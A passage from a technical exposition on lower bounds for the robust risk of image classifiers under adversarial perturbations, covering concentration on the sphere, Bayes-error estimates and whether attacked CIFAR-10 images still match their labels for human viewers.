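With p = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, this bound is 0.37 at r = 0.01 and 0.49 at r = 0.02. If inputs can be changed by 2 per cent of their length, even the best classifier is hardly better than a constant one. The same bound holds when the classes are two hemispheres, so a complicated boundary is not the cause.

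A sample from this distribution would look perfectly separated. Two random points on the sphere are about 1.4 apart, and the probability that they are within 0.04 of each other is below 10^(−4000), so no feasible sample would contain a conflict at r = 0.02. Wide gaps between sampled images therefore can't rule out a risk close to 1/2 unless we also know something about how the images are distributed.

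Many concentration arguments start instead from the errors that a classifier already makes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, gives an informal version for the sphere. If the errors fill more than a negligible part of the sphere, most of the sphere lies close to an error. In 3,072 dimensions, if errors fill 1 per cent of the sphere, at least half of the sphere lies within 0.042 of an error and about 99 per cent lies within 0.084.

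This result does not bound R*_U because it uses the error-region convention from the first section, which measures the distance to the nearest error and gives the true labelling function zero risk. Bhagoji and colleagues note that the concentration bounds of Mahloujifar and colleagues and of Dohmatob depend on a classifier's ordinary error and apply only above a certain radius, whereas the transport bound can be positive even if some classifier makes no ordinary errors.

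*From Approximation to Emergence* treats the sphere result as a warning about geometry, not as a proof that robust image classification is impossible. Real images are not uniform on a sphere, and they may lie near a surface of much lower dimension. If two sets on the sphere are more than 2r apart, the isoperimetric inequality implies that at least one of them covers at most about Q(r√p) of the sphere. For r = 0.1 and p = 3,072, this is less than one part in 50 million, so zero risk at that radius requires at least one of two classes to lie within a fraction that small.

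Photographs plausibly meet this requirement, since an image with random pixel values almost never looks like a cat. But a small volume is not sufficient, because the parallel segments have zero area and their risk is still 1/2. The classes must also stay apart within the small region they occupy, and the theory of concentration provides no information about this beyond the measurements.

### Estimates of the Bayes error

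R*_U is at least the standard Bayes risk R* when the adversary may leave inputs unchanged, so an estimate of R* would give another lower bound. We can strengthen this bound by adding random noise from within the permitted set to every input and estimating the Bayes risk of the noisy data. The adversary could add the same noise, so no classifier can have a robust risk below the Bayes risk of the noisy data.

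Estimating the overlap between classes is difficult because most photographs occur only once in a collection, so the data don't show how often a given photograph's label would vary. An estimator has to use labels from similar images or assume a shape for the distribution, and either choice can make the classes appear to overlap when they don't. Suppose we fit normal distributions with the correct means and variances to classes that are uniform on [0, 1] and [1.2, 2.2]. The fitted distributions overlap and have a Bayes error of about 1.9 per cent, while the true value is zero. Asking several people to label each image avoids this problem for R*, but we still need a separate estimate of the overlap that perturbations cause.

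Trained networks can be used to check such estimates, because a valid lower bound can't exceed any classifier's robust risk. If an estimate put R*_U for CIFAR-10 above 0.26 at 8/255, either the estimate would be too high or AutoAttack would have missed many adversarial examples for the network of Bartoldson and colleagues.

### Perturbations that change what people see

The usual radii are supposed to be small enough to leave the visible class unchanged. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this in a small study, where they asked people to classify attacked CIFAR-10 images that had fooled their best network. In one example, people no longer saw a horse in an altered picture of one. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10 per cent of attacked images, which puts human accuracy under this attack at about 90 per cent. The network misclassifies 26 per cent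 of attacked images, so if it gets all of the images with ill-fitting labels wrong, they account for about four in ten of its errors.

The attack targeted the network, so an attack designed to fool people might succeed more often. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that images made to attack a robustly trained network fool people more easily than images made to attack an ordinary one.

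R*_U can be zero even when people misclassify attacked inputs. Suppose class 0 is always at 0, class 1 is always at 10, and the adversary can move inputs by up to 4. If people label everything above 3 as class 1, the adversary can make them misclassify every class 0 example by moving it to 4. But class 0 examples can't get above 4 and class 1 examples can't get below 6, so a threshold at 5 has zero robust risk.

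An altered horse creates a conflict only if it is also a permitted alteration of a real image from another class. If people see the altered horse as a deer, there must be a real picture of a deer within 8/255 of it, and hence within 16/255, or about 0.063, of the original horse. The CIFAR-10 training set contains no such pair, since its closest differently labelled images are 0.212 apart. Images outside the training set might still conflict, depending on whether a camera could produce a deer within 8/255 of the altered horse or whether the attack leaves patterns that no photograph would have.

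Rotated digits are a more likely source of conflict. People read an upside-down 6 as a 9, and digit datasets contain real 9s. If the adversary may only rotate images, a conflict requires a 9 that exactly matches a rotated 6, which is unlikely in handwriting. If the adversary may also change each pixel slightly, a close match is enough.

Where there is no conflict, a classifier with zero robust risk must still answer "horse" when an attack has changed a horse image so that people see a deer. Bartoldson and colleagues regard such images as invalid and argue that attacks should produce only images that still fit the original label. Removing the invalid images from U(x) can't raise R*_U, and it would lower the risk if two classes meet only at invalid images.
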